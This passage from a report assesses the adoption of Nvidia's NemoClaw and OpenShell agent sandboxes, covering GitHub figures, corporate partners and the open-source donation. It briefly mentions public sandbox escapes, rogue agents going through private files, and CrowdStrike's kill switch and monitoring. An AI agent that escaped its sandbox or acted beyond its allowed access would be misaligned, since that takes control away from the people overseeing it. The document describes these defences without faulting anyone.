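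Shortly before NemoClaw's launch, The Information predicted a wave of safer, "enterprise-ready" versions of OpenClaw from companies including Nvidia, Perplexity and Genspark. It also reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, which helps explain why sellers saw a market for safer versions.

NanoClaw was a more direct alternative, an open-source project that reduces OpenClaw to a much smaller program and runs it in a Docker container. The week before Nvidia's announcement, Docker added support for running NanoClaw inside a small virtual machine as well. The virtual machine adds a barrier that NemoClaw's standard container lacks, but NemoClaw has unusually detailed rules for web requests, so neither design is clearly safer for every purpose.

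IDC analyst Jim Mercer thought that it was too soon to judge the two technically but that Nvidia had more influence in this field than Docker. Volk replied, in effect, that developers who already worked in Docker Desktop would find Docker's version more convenient. Volk also pointed out that OpenShell had only 55 stars on GitHub; NanoClaw had more than 20,000.

Perplexity's position has changed the most. In March it was selling its own alternative to OpenClaw, and by December it was adding OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox, to its Portable Computer. A company can use OpenShell and still compete with NemoClaw by supplying its own agent to run inside the sandbox.

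### Stars, contributors and downloads

OpenShell's 55 stars came in its first days and said little about its prospects. NemoClaw has a longer record:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Around May | 1,559 new stars in 30 days | New public bookmarks on GitHub |
| Around May | 1,130 pull requests in 30 days | Proposed changes to the code |
| Around May | 619 issues in 30 days | Bug reports, questions and requests |
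| October | 22,679 stars in total, 143 of them in the last 30 days | All bookmarks since March |
| 3 November | About 22,900 stars, 86 of them in the last week | The same |
| 3 November | Apparently 3,200 forks | People's own copies of the code |
| 3 November | Apparently 186 contributors | People whose changes are in the project |

The May figures come from SourcePulse's *NemoClaw by NVIDIA* and the October figures from OpenAlternative's *NemoClaw*. The November figures for Nvidia's repository come from the tracking site Star History, which doesn't clearly label the last two.

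New interest in NemoClaw fell sharply over the summer. It gained less than a tenth as many GitHub stars in the 30 days before OpenAlternative's count as in the period SourcePulse measured. About two thirds of its stars probably date from its first two months, although it was also among GitHub's trending projects on two days in June. NemoClaw's total is less than a tenth of OpenClaw's total in early March, and only slightly more than NanoClaw's at that time.

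People star a project only once, so new stars can slow down even if use doesn't. In May, NemoClaw received almost 40 pull requests and more than 20 new issues a day. But a large number of issues can mean many users, many faults or both, and Nvidia's own staff may account for much of the activity.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a count of NemoClaw downloads or working installations. A download count could overstate adoption, because automated tests can download the same software thousands of times and an owner who rebuilds a sandbox may download its image again. Nvidia could produce a better figure from the installer's anonymous usage reports, which should show at least roughly how many installations succeed.

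In November, Barkley, who works for Nvidia, claimed that "hundreds of organizations" had used OpenShell and that the project had received "tens of thousands of contributions". Barkley didn't define what counted as use or as a contribution. The first figure could include organizations that only tried OpenShell briefly, and the second could include comments as well as major features.

### Corporate adopters

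Company announcements often don't distinguish clearly between NemoClaw and OpenShell. Everyone who uses NemoClaw also uses OpenShell, but a company can use OpenShell without installing NemoClaw.

On 1 December, Nvidia announced that ten American companies had adopted OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. It did not say in that list that they had adopted NemoClaw. "Adopted" also covers different relationships with OpenShell. Nous Research makes the Hermes agent, while CrowdStrike sells security software that connects to OpenShell. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, might use OpenShell for its own agents, install it for clients, or both.

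The public evidence for the main companies is as follows:

| Company | Software | Reported activity | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | NemoClaw | Cut the time to check chip designs from weeks to hours | Reported use |
| Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes | NemoClaw | Building AI engineers | Development work |
| ServiceNow and Perplexity | OpenShell | Adding it to their own products | Announced integrations |
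| CrowdStrike | OpenShell | Connecting its monitoring and kill switch | Integration, partly still planned |
| Google | OpenShell | Working with Nvidia to connect it to Agent Substrate, which runs large numbers of agents | Joint development |
| Databricks, EY, IBM, Palantir, Rockwell Automation and Skild AI | OpenShell | Adopted it | Nvidia's statement |
| Adobe, Atlassian, Salesforce and SAP | Agent Toolkit | Expected to add parts of it to their products | Plans from March |

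Cadence is the closest thing to a documented user of NemoClaw. OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software, lists Cadence's result as a real-world use. A large saving is plausible because checking a chip design involves many repetitive tests that an agent can run and correct. But the figure doesn't separate NemoClaw's effect from that of the model or Cadence's tools, and a sandbox alone wouldn't make the work faster. Any use on live work would also have gone against Nvidia's advice.

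The March announcements described plans. heise's *NemoClaw* reported that companies such as SAP and Siemens were "expected to integrate" parts of the Agent Toolkit, though not necessarily OpenShell or NemoClaw. Of the ten launch partners that TechTarget named, only CrowdStrike and ServiceNow are also on Nvidia's December list, although IBM owns a third, Red Hat. The others have not necessarily dropped out, since both lists are selections and the December one covers only American companies, which rules out SAP.

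CrowdStrike was among the partners in March, and by October it had begun connecting Falcon Guardian to OpenShell. On 1 December it announced that it was bringing its "AI Kill Switch" to OpenShell to "stop rogue agents where they execute", in the words of the summary Targeted News Service carried.

According to 商傳媒's *輝達攜手CrowdStrike推緊急中止機制 防堵企業AI代理失控* (2026), authorized security staff will be able to use an emergency stop to cut off a particular agent when they detect a threat. A model called SafeMind helps identify harmful instructions and unsafe actions. The emergency stop could halt an agent going through private files, but it can't undo anything the agent has already sent or deleted, and somebody has to notice the problem in time.

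As of December, CrowdStrike also planned to put its sensors inside OpenShell to monitor processes, file activity and network traffic. The sensors could fill a gap in OpenShell's own log.

### What changed by December

Nvidia seems to have taken the early criticism seriously. In March, Futurum and Timsah argued that a sandbox wasn't enough. In September, Nvidia announced Sentry as a second layer. By December, it was also promoting partners' monitoring tools, and the discussion had shifted to which additional controls agents need.

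In November, Nvidia donated OpenShell, but not NemoClaw, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. This partly answered the complaint that Nvidia was drawing everyone toward its own products. Jim Zemlin, who heads the foundation's parent organization, the Linux Foundation, said the gift would provide "a shared foundation to build on", though praise was to be expected from the recipient. OpenShell entered at the foundation's "Sandbox" level, which is for early-stage projects and is unrelated to the sandboxes OpenShell creates.

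Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, thought the donation "should have been big news". Kelly (2026) reported in *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* that it received little attention because Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, two days after the announcement. Brock called the donation a "last action" in support of open source, which leaves open how much Nvidia's next leader will care about it.

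Press opinion of the software doesn't seem to have followed its security record, since OpenShell was described as "watertight" a month after the first sandbox escapes became public. The Register remained unimpressed by OpenClaw and called the project's own security changes in OpenClaw 2.0 "glitter" on a "dumpster fire", but that criticism was not about NemoClaw.

On paper, NemoClaw is easier for developers to install than it was in March, but it is hard to tell whether they now like it better. The most detailed complaints date from its first weeks, and there appears to be no user survey or long-term independent trial. The specialists who commented at launch don't seem to have published updated assessments, so it is unclear whether Timsah, for example, would consider today's logs and CrowdStrike's kill switch sufficient.
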